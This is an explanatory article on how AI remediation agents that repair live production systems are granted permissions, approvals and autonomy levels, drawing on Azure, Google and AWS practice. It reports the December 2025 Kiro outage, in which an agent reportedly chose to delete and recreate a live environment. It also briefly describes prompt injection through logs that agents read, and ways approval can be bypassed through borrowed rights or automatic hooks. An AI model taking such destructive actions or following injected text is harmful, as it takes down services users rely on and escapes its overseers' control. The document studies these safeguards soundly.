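# AI agents that repair live production systems: their authority, their reach and how their changes are classified

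## Incidents, repairs and the agents that now carry them out

A remediation agent is an AI agent that changes live computer systems to end an outage. Companies that run online services have always needed people to do this work, and many now hand part of it to software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The agent reads alarms and logs, works out what has probably gone wrong, and makes the repair if its operator allows it. It might return a faulty release to the previous version or send customers' traffic to machines that still work. An agent with enough access to end an outage can also cause one, so companies have to decide which changes it may make without a person's approval.

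### Incidents and mitigations

Production means the live systems that real users depend on, not the copies developers use for testing. An incident is an event in which a production system fails or degrades and someone must respond. The definition in AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020), part of the widely used ITIL guidance on running IT services, includes any unplanned reduction in a service's quality, so slowness counts as well as outright failure. Most sizeable services keep an engineer on call, which means that one person on a rota responds to alarms at any hour. At Google and many other companies, that person works in site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline Google began over twenty years ago. The "AI SRE" products now on sale take their name from it.

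A mitigation is an action that ends or limits the harm of an incident, whether or not it removes the cause. In ITIL, incident management restores normal service as quickly as possible, while problem management, a separate job, looks for "problems", meaning the causes or potential causes of one or more incidents. Engineers usually mitigate first because, according to a guide the technical publisher O'Reilly produced with Google, an outage does the most harm while users can see it, and the search for a cause is very hard to shorten. A team whose only remedies are specific to one fault has to finish investigating before it can help users. O'Reilly therefore advises teams to keep a few "generic" mitigations ready, which work against many kinds of outage and which an engineer can use without fully understanding the current one.

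The most common repair is the rollback, which returns software or configuration to an earlier version. It often works because most production problems begin with a change, as Google Cloud notes in an article on rollbacks. A restart clears any bad state that has built up in a program's memory. Adding capacity means running more copies of a program so that an overloaded service can keep up. Engineers can also drain a failing site, which means sending its traffic to another region where the service still works. Finally, they can switch off a single feature and leave the rest of the service running. They usually do this with a feature flag, a setting that turns code on or off without a new release.

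Some understanding is still necessary. In O'Reilly's example, an engineer drains a site where a new release is failing, and the same errors appear half an hour later when the next site receives the release. O'Reilly also warns that far too many teams believe they have safe rollbacks and discover otherwise during an outage, and that nobody can know a mitigation's knock-on effects before using it in a real incident. AI-written code has made rollbacks harder. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues at Google write in *AI in SRE* that when dozens of changes go out in rapid succession, rolling back to the last good version may also remove bug fixes and security patches that arrived in between. They favour feature flags, and small patches that an AI system writes for the specific fault, over wholesale rollback.

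### A checkout that fails at 3 a.m.

A hypothetical online shop runs in two regions. Shortly before 3 a.m., a routine release changes the checkout service's configuration and introduces a wrong address for the card payment processor. Customers can still fill their baskets but cannot pay. The alarm reaches the shop's remediation agent before the on-call engineer is awake. The agent can roll back the configuration, restart the checkout servers, move traffic to the other region, or delete the whole checkout environment and recreate it from templates.

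The rollback is the obvious choice here, provided the old configuration still works with everything else the shop has released since. A restart would not help, because the servers would read the same wrong address when they came back up, although it would have been a good choice if the fault had been in the servers' memory. Moving traffic to the other region helps only if the release has not yet reached it, and that region must then carry twice its usual load.

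Rebuilding is the most drastic option and takes the longest, but it can fix faults that nobody has identified. It also destroys anything the templates do not record, such as orders waiting in a queue. If the templates already contain the wrong address, the new environment will fail exactly as the old one did. Whichever action the agent takes, somebody still has to find out afterwards how a wrong address got through testing.

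### Identities, permissions and the control plane

The agent's access determines which of these actions it can take. Each person or program that uses the infrastructure has an identity, a unique name to which administrators attach rights. A permission is what the infrastructure will technically let an identity do, such as read the checkout's logs or delete one of its servers. Administrators usually bundle permissions into roles, such as one for anyone who operates the checkout, and give each identity one or more roles. The infrastructure carries out a command if the identity behind it holds the right permission. It does not check whether the command is a good idea, so a role that covers deletion also allows disastrous deletions.

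An agent needs an identity like any other user of the system, and Google's rules forbid giving it an engineer's. Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE*, a shorter article on the same programme, lists a strong identity with its own roles and permissions among the conditions that every agent must meet. Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that if the agent's identity is distinct from any person's, people can tell from the records which actions came from an agent, and the infrastructure can reserve certain actions for humans. An agent that ran on its developer's standing credentials would also have all of the developer's access, and in their example a single bad prompt could then bring down serving infrastructure worldwide. Google's agents are instead supposed to receive access on demand, with only the permissions that the task requires.

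The most important permissions concern the control plane, the systems that configure and direct other systems. Engineers distinguish it from the data plane, which does the work that users see. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes the data plane of Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, as the serving path that carries each chat request from the user to a model. In the shop, a customer's payment travels through the data plane. The rollback, the shift of traffic and the rebuild are commands to the control plane, where one command can reconfigure hundreds of machines at once.

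Google has therefore put another layer between its agents and these commands. Its AI Operator, the agent that responds first to production alerts, cannot run a raw script against production. It sends the proposed action to a separate system that checks whether the action is safe before anything changes.

### Repair scripts and language-model agents

Automated repair is much older than language models. A traditional repair script follows a fixed procedure, such as restoring the previous configuration if checkout errors pass 5 percent within ten minutes of a release. An engineer writes the script, colleagues can read and test it, and it does the same thing every time its condition holds. But it only handles failures that somebody foresaw. This script would fix a release that set the wrong payment address, but it would do nothing if the card company changed its own address when there had been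 no recent release.

A remediation agent is a language model connected to tools for searching logs and measurements and, sometimes, for running commands that change production. It composes its plan during the incident. Somarouthu explains why this suits the work. A dip in availability might come from a shortage of capacity, a fraud attack, a bad deployment or a badly tuned alarm. The evidence for each is in a different place, and each finding determines what to check next. In one case, an alarm fired at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's responses were stalling partway through. Less than 14 minutes later, the agent had added a diagnosis to the ticket, ruled out the competing explanations and recommended a next step. It had not determined whether the cause was a software bug or the scaling of capacity, and the on-call engineer had to decide what to do next. Almost all of the agent's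 work is investigation, with 96.9 percent of its tool calls only reading data.

Google's AI Operator also carries out repairs. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it runs several investigations in parallel, tests hypotheses about the cause and picks a mitigation. It then waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears. If it does not, the agent investigates again and forms a new plan. When the agent cannot find the cause, or the situation falls outside its operating limits, it hands the incident and its notes to a person.

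This flexibility makes agents less predictable. Malesevic and Heiser call today's AI-based systems "very powerful and not always deterministic", so the same alarm may lead to different actions on different nights. A reviewer can read the shop's rollback script line by line beforehand, but the agent's plan does not yet exist, so the reviewer can examine only its tools, permissions and past behaviour. In practice the two approaches overlap, since an agent may only choose among ready-made procedures. Each step is then as fixed as in a script, although the agent still chooses the steps, their targets and their order. Google has also kept its older automation for processes it already handles well, on the principle that these do not need an AI replacement.

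It is still unclear how good the agents' judgment is. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a talk on using Anthropic's own model in real incidents, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the company, rates the model as superhuman at reading logs but finds that it still confuses correlation with causation. Models have improved since that talk, but in October Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported much the same weakness in *Introducing Devin Oncall*, even though their company, Cognition, sells an AI software engineer, Devin. They write that earlier agents tended to announce an answer too soon and to attempt large code changes where a rollback would have been enough, and that agents still stop at the first plausible cause in complicated production systems. Cognition's remedy is a second agent that reviews the first one's reasoning as it works. One error it looks for is treating a recent release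 as the proven cause of a failure when it is only a lead. The shop's agent would risk this error if a harmless release happened to precede an unrelated fault.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

ITIL defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect a service, directly or indirectly, so everything the shop's agent might do to the checkout is a change. ITIL sorts changes into three classes. A standard change is a routine, low-risk change of a type that the organisation has approved in advance. Atlassian's *Types of change management for ITSM teams* lists adding storage and swapping a failing router for an identical one among its examples. A normal change, such as a move to a new data centre, needs individual assessment and approval before anyone makes it. An emergency change, typically a security patch or the repair of a major incident, is urgent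 and follows a shortened procedure, with part of the review afterwards.

Mathenge and Hall explain in *Change Enablement in ITIL 4* that a supervisor may authorise a small normal change while a large one may go to a board, and that emergency changes often have a smaller group of approvers who can act fast. An emergency does not by itself remove the need for approval. Under the process in *Change types* (2026), the documentation for ServiceNow's widely used IT management program, an emergency change skips peer review but still goes to the change advisory board, which authorises significant changes.

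PeopleCert, the company that now publishes ITIL, announced a new version in January 2026. Jouravlev and Griffith, in *ITIL Foundation (Version 5), what's new?*, describe it as an evolution of ITIL 4 that takes account of AI from the start. The definitions of incident management, problem management and change enablement (ITIL's name for assessing and authorising changes) in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* match those of ITIL 4 word for word. ITIL 4 defines standard and emergency changes by their risk, familiarity and urgency, and does not mention whether a person or a machine carries them out. The shop's rollback could therefore be a standard change if the shop had approved such rollbacks in advance, and an emergency change if it had not.

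### Who uses remediation agents in late 2026

Companies now use these agents for work ranging from diagnosis to unattended repair. Google's AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents; it repairs minor ones alone and asks a person to approve critical operations. Cognition reports that Devin Oncall handles thousands of production alerts a day, though "handling" an alert may mean only investigating it. RV Tech, the joint venture of Rivian and Volkswagen, uses it to analyse customers' reports of vehicle faults for engineers to review. At the software company Reducto it often fixes medium-severity problems, or prepares and tests a code change, before it pages anyone, and at AngelList it has dealt with half of incidents from start to finish. Amazon's Kiro team uses its agent for diagnosis and leaves the decision to the engineer. The agents in LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* take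 an alert as far as a proposed code fix without routine human involvement. On November 3 Honeycomb (2026), which sells monitoring software, introduced agents that act only within limits set by the customer's team. A month later, at Amazon's re:Invent conference, the start-up NeuBird launched a product that puts an agent in charge of the whole response and calls in people when it needs their judgment. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports an interview at the conference in which NeuBird's president said that some customers had been receiving millions of alerts a day, and that the agent can also build and roll out security patches, subject to the customer's own policies and approvals.

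## Permission, approval and autonomy: what an agent's authority consists of

An agent's authority consists of its permissions, the rules on approval and its autonomy level. Saying that the online shop's agent "can" roll back the checkout does not specify all three. Permissions determine whether the infrastructure accepts the command, approval rules determine whether somebody must agree beforehand, and the autonomy level determines whether the agent does the whole job alone or stops halfway and hands over to an engineer.

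### How the three parts vary

Permissions are the rights attached to the agent's identity. An approval is a decision by someone other than the acting agent to allow a particular change. The approver is normally a person, though a company can use a separate program instead. The autonomy level is the set of steps, from detection to execution, that the agent completes without a person.

Suppose the shop gives its agent a role that permits everything, even deleting the checkout environment, but requires the on-call engineer to approve each command. The agent could destroy the checkout only with the engineer's agreement, so the shop's safety depends on how carefully the engineer reads a proposal at 3 a.m. The shop could instead let the agent restart the checkout servers without approval and do nothing else. The worst this agent can do is restart healthy servers, perhaps repeatedly, but it can't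 fix the wrong payment address. A broad role without approval gives the quickest repairs, but one bad diagnosis can wipe out the orders waiting in the queue. With a narrow role and approval of every step, the agent saves the engineer almost no work.

An agent's autonomy level can change while its role and the approval rule stay the same. If an engineer must approve every rollback, the agent might recommend one in the ticket and leave the engineer to carry it out, or it might prepare the command and run it as soon as the engineer clicks a button. The agent completes one more step in the second case, under the same approval rule. Approval rules can also differ between companies whose agents do exactly the same work, with one company requiring one approver and the other requiring two.

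The parts of an agent's authority are only partly independent, because a setting in one can make a setting in another irrelevant, at least until somebody changes the first. An agent that must wait for a person's approval before every change is not fully autonomous, and an agent without permission to change anything cannot carry out a repair, even if it is free to decide on one.

### Azure SRE Agent's permission levels and run modes

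Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's remediation agent for its Azure cloud, keeps permission and approval unusually separate. When Microsoft opened it to all customers in March 2026, the company was running more than 1,300 of these agents on its own services and credited them with mitigating over 35,000 incidents. During the 2025 preview, the agent needed the customer's approval for any action it took on their behalf, according to Microsoft's *Create and use an Azure SRE Agent (preview)*. Customers can now choose whether to require approval. According to Microsoft's *Run Modes*, permissions determine whether the agent can reach a resource, run modes determine whether it should ask before acting, and a change to Azure infrastructure has to satisfy both.

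Azure creates an identity for each new agent, and the customer chooses which resource groups (sets of related servers, databases and other resources) the agent will look after. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes two levels. At the Reader level, the identity can view those resources and search their logs and measurements. The Privileged level adds roles that let it change resources of the types found in those groups. Even a Reader agent can make some changes, because both levels include a role that lets the identity close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the larger unit to which the resource groups belong.

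The run modes are Review and Autonomous. In Review mode the agent investigates, proposes a fix and waits for someone to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode it makes the change at once and reports what it did. Customers set the mode separately for each scheduled task and each response plan, which tells the agent how to handle a type of incident. Microsoft set out in March 2026 what happens in each combination when the agent wants to change something:

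| Permission level | Run mode | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged | Review | Asks for consent, then makes the change with its own permissions |
| Privileged | Autonomous | Makes the change with its own permissions, without asking |
| Reader | Review | Asks for consent, then asks for temporary use of a person's rights |
| Reader | Autonomous | Asks for temporary use of a person's rights |

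In the last row, the agent is in Autonomous mode and does not wait for approval, but because it has only Reader permissions, it must still wait for somebody to lend it the right to act. At 3 a.m., the checkout would stay down until that person woke up. The agent's settings and permissions are also separate when it works in another company's cloud. Microsoft added a connection to Google Cloud in November 2026, and according to its *azure sre agent* blog, choosing "Write" in the connection's settings grants the agent no additional permissions in Google Cloud.

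Microsoft has since loosened one of the defaults. In March, new response plans started in Review mode, and an agent-wide setting capped the autonomy that any plan could have. By June, Microsoft had made Autonomous the default for response plans and turned the agent-wide setting into a fallback for plans with no mode of their own. It still advises customers to use Review for production incidents and to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before switching reliable plans to Autonomous. The default mode is therefore now the opposite of what Microsoft recommends for production. The main restraint on a new agent is its permission level, which still defaults to Reader. If a customer later raises the agent to Privileged without checking the plans' modes, every plan left on the default will start making repairs that nobody has approved.

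### Who approves, and who lends their rights

Only people with the product's Administrator role can approve a change. In an example from Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration problem, the agent drafts a plan, and a manager with the Administrator role reviews and approves the plan before the agent carries it out. The owner of an Azure subscription does not automatically have this right, although the portal offers the role to owners who have no access to the agent yet. So the right to change a server is separate from the right to approve the agent's change to it. But Administrators can also give the agent instructions, and the list of roles does not require the requester and the approver to be different people.

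When the agent lacks a permission, it can borrow an administrator's. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent first tries the command with its own identity. If Azure refuses, the agent reports the refusal, and the administrator's button changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions". Clicking it both approves the change and supplies the permission. The agent then reruns the command with the administrator's credentials, and the result includes the administrator's name. If the administrator also lacks the permission, the command still fails.

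The loan ends with the task. The agent can reuse it for every operation in a deep investigation, but not in another task or session. While the loan lasts, the Reader level does not limit the agent, which can do anything the administrator who granted the loan can do. A company that wants to know what its Reader agents could do must therefore also check what its administrators can do.

Some restrictions apply at both permission levels and in both run modes. The agent refuses every Azure command to delete or remove resources and directs people to the Azure portal instead. It refuses all commands to Key Vault, the service where customers store passwords and encryption keys. It also checks for locks before changing a resource, and it cannot modify one with a read-only lock. The ban on deletions is built into the agent's software, so it applies even if the agent's role includes the right to delete.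 The ban would stop the agent from deleting and rebuilding the shop's checkout environment, but not from restarting all the checkout servers at once or moving the service to machines too small for its traffic.

Customers can adjust all this with rules for individual tools. Microsoft lets administrators deny a command everywhere, allow it, or require the agent to ask for approval. An "allow" rule makes the command run immediately, even in Review mode. An "ask" rule has no effect in Autonomous mode, where the system approves the command automatically. Any user can add an "allow" rule for a single conversation unless an administrator has denied the command for the whole agent. This seems to conflict with the restriction of approvals to administrators, because a junior engineer who isn't allowed to approve one restart can apparently exempt restarts from approval for the rest of the conversation.

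Administrators can also install hooks, which are scripts or language models that evaluate a command before it runs. A hook can approve a command without human involvement and can override an administrator's "deny" rule. The change then has an approver separate from the acting agent, but that approver isn't a person. An operator's report that "every change is approved" therefore doesn't show whether a person reviewed the changes.

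Review mode covers changes to Azure infrastructure, but the agent can still send emails, post messages in Microsoft Teams and query outside data sources without approval. A customer who wants to require approval for those actions has to add a rule or a hook.

### Google's five autonomy levels

Microsoft's customers choose between two modes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a finer scale at Google, with levels from L0 to L4 that show whether a human or an automated system performs each of five functions:

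| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Mitigate | Actuate | Self-direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | System | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | System | System | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | System | System | Person | System | Person |
| L3, high | System | System | System | System | Person |
| L4, full | System | System | System | System | System |

Monitoring means noticing that something is wrong, such as a sudden drop in completed payments. The table lists it as automatic at every level, but the accompanying text describes all activities at L0 as "human-driven" and says that automation extends to monitoring at L1. The table is probably more accurate, because the text also says that people investigate alerts at L0, and alerts normally come from automated monitoring. This discrepancy matters little for remediation agents, which all work above L0.

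At L1, the agent takes over investigation, the search for an incident's cause. This has some value even if the agent changes nothing. Google compared incidents with and without an AI-written hypothesis about the cause and found that the hypothesis alone cut the average time to mitigation by 10 percent.

The table calls its third column "Mitigate", but the text calls the same function approval. L2 only makes sense if the column means approval, because otherwise both a human and a machine would carry out the mitigation. At L1 and L2, a person decides whether the shop's rollback may go ahead. At L3, the system decides, but only in specific, well-defined scenarios.

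Actuation, the execution of the change, becomes automatic at L2. L1 and L2 therefore differ only in who runs the rollback after a person approves it, and L2 and L3 differ only in who approves it.

Agents direct their own work only at L4. An agent at this level plans a series of actions for an incident that no simple playbook covers, checks the effect of each one, and changes its strategy or undoes a step if things get worse, until the service is stable again. Suppose the shop's agent rolls back the configuration and finds that the old version no longer works with a newer database. An L4 agent would look for another solution itself, whereas an L3 agent should hand the problem to an engineer.

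Google assigns a level to each kind of work rather than to an agent as a whole. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents, and a separate safety system can move a request from L3 down to L2 if the risk looks high. The boundary between L3 and L4 is less sharp than it appears in the table, because AI Operator already makes a new plan when its first repair fails, which is part of the definition of L4.

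The scale does not cover permission. An L2 agent might have rights over traffic in every region, while an L4 agent might look after one small internal service. Google covers permission in its separate rules on agents' identities and access. The level also does not indicate how many people must approve a change or how senior they are. On this scale, a Privileged Azure SRE Agent is at L2 in Review mode and at L3 or above in Autonomous mode. A Reader agent in Autonomous mode is in practice also at L2, because a person has to click before it can change anything.

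### The Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, and the company publicly disputed the story. They disagreed mainly about which part of an agent's authority had failed, although neither side put it that way.

Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes in mid-December 2025 to a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, relaying the newspaper's report, adds that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that was normally required. Gizmodo summarises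 the same report slightly differently, saying that Kiro usually needs two people to approve its changes but in this case was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", after engineers let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

Amazon replied in a blog post that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, in only one of 39 regions, which was in mainland China. Amazon said that it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.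 It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the disagreement is mainly about where it happened.

Despite the tone of the reply, both also accept that the December outage took place, that an engineer's permissions were too broad and that Amazon introduced mandatory peer review afterwards. In its post, Amazon calls the interruption "brief" but doesn't say how long it lasted, and it neither confirms nor denies that Kiro chose to delete the environment.

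According to Amazon, the outage was a permissions failure, and a correctly configured role would have blocked the deletion, whoever requested it. The company also said that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action. If so, the outage could have happened in two ways, and Amazon's statements do not establish which. Somebody may have configured Kiro to act without asking, in which case its autonomy level was too high for a live system. Or Kiro may have asked and the engineer may have agreed, in which case requiring approval did not prevent the outage.

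According to the *Financial Times*, Kiro had its operator's permissions, no second engineer had to approve the change, and nobody intervened between the decision and the deletion. Tightening any one of these three parts of the agent's authority might have prevented the outage. A narrower role would certainly have stopped the deletion, but a second engineer would have stopped it only if the proposal made clear that a live service would go down and the engineer took the time to read it.

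Peer review, the remedy Amazon names, concerns approval rather than permission. The Decoder says the late arrival of such safeguards is hard to reconcile with the claim that the incidents were simply user error. The timing is weak evidence against Amazon, because a sensible company would also add peer review after a purely human mistake. But adding it does suggest that Amazon did not think correcting one role was enough.

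Azure's arrangement would have solved only part of the problem. An agent that borrows an administrator's rights for a single task also gets any rights the administrator should not have had. The built-in refusal to delete would have been more useful here, because it works even when a role is misconfigured.

### Whether "user error" excludes "agent error"

Amazon attributes the outage to user error and not AI, roughly because the role was wrong and would have let any tool or person cause the same outage. The newspaper's sources support the claim about the role, and there is no particular reason to doubt it, but the conclusion does not follow. If those sources are right, the outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose to delete. Either a better role or a better choice by Kiro would have kept Cost Explorer up, so the user error does not rule out an error by the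 agent.

The claim that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result is true, but it doesn't establish how likely that result was. An engineer who knows that customers are using a system will probably hesitate before deleting it, while an agent may have no information showing that the system is live. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. It may be right, since people also delete live systems by accident, and one outage cannot show whether AI tools make such mistakes more or less common.

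A defender of Amazon could answer that tools do not commit errors and that the person who runs a tool is responsible for what it does. This is a reasonable rule for accountability, and it keeps companies from blaming their software, but it does not fully explain what went wrong. A company that accepted it as an explanation would correct the agent's role without asking why the agent chose deletion over a smaller repair. Some agents legitimately need broad roles, and whether a fault becomes an outage then depends mostly on how well the agent chooses a repair.

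Kiro may also have made no error. If its instructions described the environment as disposable, deleting it and starting again was a defensible plan, and the mistake was in the instructions. Amazon's internal review of the outage presumably shows what information Kiro had, but the public accounts do not include this.

The word "user" is also vague, since it could mean the engineer who ran Kiro or the person who configured the role. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which sounds more like a mistake by whoever set the permissions than by the engineer. Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant, complained that the company was putting more energy into defending AI's reputation than into defending its engineers.

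### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Within weeks, a similar dispute arose over Amazon's retail website, which had several serious outages in one week. One lasted six hours and, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting about the outages. The reports do not show whether the deletion was meant to correct a mistake or to protect the tools' reputation.

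Amazon responded in March that the outages were separate and unrelated, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still described the cause as unrelated to AI, arguing that its systems had allowed an engineering team's error to have a broader impact than it should have. This is the same reasoning Amazon used in February, and it has the same weakness, because poor containment explains why the damage spread so far but not why the engineer made the wrong change.

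In this incident, unlike the Kiro outage, the AI tool only gave advice and an engineer acted on it, according to Amazon. That is L1 on Google's scale, where people approve and execute every change. Taking permissions away from the tool would not have prevented the incident, because the engineer used their own. A second engineer might have caught the error, but only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked the advice against another source.

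Wharton reports that Amazon later required additional reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes, and interprets this as putting humans back in the loop. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false. In the one incident where Amazon acknowledges that an AI tool played a part, a human was already in the loop and made the change.

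## How much permission a repair needs

A role without the right to delete would have kept Cost Explorer running in December 2025. But an agent with that role could not help when the only repair is to delete a corrupted environment. Security engineers usually follow the principle of least privilege, giving each identity only the permissions its task requires. This is easy for a program that sends invoices every Friday, but a remediation agent's task changes with every incident, so whoever writes its role does not know what it will have to repair.

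### The argument for broad permission

The argument for giving the agent broad permission has three premises:

1. Nobody can foresee every incident.
2. Repairing an unforeseen incident may take almost any operation that the infrastructure offers.
3. Obtaining a permission during an incident takes time, and users suffer in the meantime.

The agent must therefore hold broad permission before the incident begins. Suppose the online shop lets its agent only roll back releases. The agent will fix the wrong payment address within minutes. If next month's fault is an expired security certificate, the agent may diagnose it correctly but only be able to wake an engineer.

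Nobody can foresee every cause of an outage, but the same few actions end many kinds of outage, which is why O'Reilly's generic mitigations are useful. The examples that AWS gives for its remediation agent fit this pattern. AWS describes seven incidents with one repair that the agent might recommend for each: two are rollbacks, four raise a capacity or a limit, and one adds a check to the code that publishes messages. AWS chose these examples for a product page, so they do not show how often real incidents need an unusual repair.

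A company can estimate how much permission repairs need by going through its own records and listing the operations that ended last year's incidents. It can then build the agent's role from that list. The list will miss some operations, especially for systems that are new this year. When an incident needs an operation that isn't on the list, the agent has to hand over to a person, as Google's AI Operator does in situations beyond its operating limits.

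Almost every operation is probably necessary for some repair, but no repair needs all of them. Correcting the shop's payment address, for example, takes permission to change one service's configuration for a minute or so. The infrastructure can therefore issue a separate credential for each action, which works for one operation on one resource and expires soon afterwards. This lets the agent get permission for almost any operation while holding very little permission at any given moment.

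Delay is a stronger objection to temporary credentials. A computer can issue them in seconds, so most of the delay comes from waiting for a person to decide. But temporary credentials also depend on more parts that can break than standing permissions do, and an outage might take down the system that issues them. According to AWS's *What's new* (2026), the company published a template in October for its agent's role that included all the settings needed to obtain credentials, so that approved actions would "no longer fail at credential time". Before that, a customer could approve a repair and have it fail because they had left out one of those settings.

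Suppose the shop has 40 incidents a year, and rollbacks, restarts and other routine repairs end 30 of them. In the other ten, a broad standing role saves the 20 minutes it would take to wake somebody who can grant the missing permission, or 200 minutes a year. One mistaken deletion that took the checkout down for 13 hours, the reported length of the Cost Explorer interruption, would add 780 minutes of downtime and cancel almost four years of savings. The broad role is worth having only if it leads to such an accident less than about once in four years. If the shop can issue narrow credentials automatically, the standing role saves almost no time, which removes most of the reason for having it.

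The three premises therefore support a fairly high limit on the permissions an agent can be given and a fast way to issue narrow credentials within that limit, but not broad permissions that the agent holds all the time.

### Reading without writing

The argument also fails to distinguish permission to read a system's data from permission to change the system. The Kiro team's agent has read-only access to the team's AWS accounts, and 96.9 percent of its tool calls only read data. Somarouthu describes an alarm that looked like a capacity shortage affecting an entire AI model. The agent matched every error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5 percent of the errors came from just two of the service's isolated sections. The investigation needed no permission to change settings in those accounts, and it exposed a hidden bug in another system that the service depended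 on.

The 96.9 percent figure is weaker evidence about repairs. It counts calls, and one call is enough to roll back a release or delete a database. In an investigation with 200 calls, about six would be something other than a read. The Kiro agent cannot change the team's AWS accounts, so none of those six calls could repair the accounts directly. They are probably messages such as notes on tickets and reports to other teams. Somarouthu mentions a shared tracker that stops ten agents from reporting the same incident ten times. The figure shows how far an agent can get with diagnosis on read-only access, but not how much write permission a repair would need.

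Broad access is easiest to justify when it is read-only. For the December 2025 preview of its agent, AWS told customers to grant only read-only permissions, but also warned that very narrow access could keep the agent from finding causes in supporting infrastructure, such as networks and databases.

Permission to read carries risks too. In August 2026 AWS let customers add more permissions to the agent's investigation role, including permission to decrypt data with the customer's encryption keys. An agent that reads widely also reads text that strangers can write, such as a log entry containing whatever a user typed into a form. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in such text in the hope that the agent will follow them. In June, AWS still listed the agent's limited ability to write as a safeguard against these attacks, because its tools could make no changes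 except by opening tickets and support cases. Two months later AWS let customers enable the agent to make other changes, so much of that protection now has to come from human approval.

### Repair by code change

An agent can also repair a fault without any permission over production, by proposing a change to the code. LaunchDarkly, which sells feature-flag software, divides this work among three agents. A triage agent investigates each alert. If it has medium or high confidence that the incident is real and that somebody can act on it, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket. A validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert, and may approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and call in a person. An implementation agent then writes the code change and opens a pull request, asking the engineer on call to review the change before it joins the main code.

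This suits the work LaunchDarkly describes, a steady stream of alerts and failed releases that used to interrupt its engineers. It is too slow for the shop at 3 a.m., because somebody would have to wake up and review the change, and the release system would have to build and deploy it, while customers still could not pay. A code change is also not much use for restarting a stuck server.

To keep the agent away from production, the method also needs someone else to decide what goes live. Many companies automatically deploy every change merged into the main code. An agent there that can merge its own pull requests can change production even if its cloud role gives it no rights.

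### The AWS agent's policy, line by line

AWS sets a very high limit on the permissions its agent can have but gives it narrow permissions in each session, and it publishes the policy that sets the limit. The agent is now called AWS Ops Agent, formerly AWS DevOps Agent. Since August 25, 2026, customers have been able to let it change their systems through "directed actions", operations that a person explicitly asks it to perform. Changes are off by default. To enable them, a customer turns on a setting and gives the agent a separate role in each AWS account where it may act. If the customer lets AWS create the role, the role comes with a ready-made policy.

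That policy, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), has two statements. Most policies name the operations they allow. The first statement here uses the keyword "NotAction", which names exceptions and allows everything else, on every resource in the account. The exceptions are all the operations of nine services:

| Name in the policy | What the service controls |
|---|---|
| account | Settings of the AWS account itself, such as contact details |
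| cognito-identity | Temporary AWS identities for the users of an app |
| iam | Users, roles and permissions in the account |
| identitystore | The company's directory of users and groups |
| organizations | Groups of accounts and the policies that apply to them |
| ram | Sharing of resources between accounts |
| rolesanywhere | Use of AWS roles by machines outside AWS |
| sso | Staff sign-in across accounts |
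| sts | Temporary credentials |

All nine concern identities, credentials or the boundaries between accounts. An agent that could change them might give itself more permission, which is a good reason to exclude them.

The second statement restores eight read-only permissions from the excluded services. Four let the agent see details of the account, such as its primary email address and the regions it can use. Two let it see details of the account's organisation and the policies in force there. One lets it list the account's roles. The last lets it decode the message that AWS returns when refusing a request, which can help the agent find out why a command failed.

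Everything else stays within the ceiling, including deleting databases, reading stored passwords, scheduling the destruction of encryption keys and switching off CloudTrail, the service that records who did what in the account. Because the policy lists only exceptions, future AWS services will also fall within the ceiling. AWS had advised customers to take the opposite approach for the role the agent uses in investigations, naming specific operations instead of allowing whole services.

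### What narrows the ceiling

AWS says the agent never operates at this ceiling. In its guide, quoted at length in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)* (Takayama, 2026), AWS explains how the permissions shrink before each change.

The agent first pauses and asks an operator, a person with the right to approve its actions. According to *ApprovalAction*, a page of AWS's technical reference, each approval carries the identifier of one paused tool call, so approving one route change does not approve the next. AWS then issues temporary credentials with a session policy, a second policy that lasts only for the session. AWS permits an operation only if the role and the session policy both allow it. The session policy covers the operation and resources that the operator approved. AWS builds session policies only from its list of supported actions,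 so the agent cannot include any other operation.

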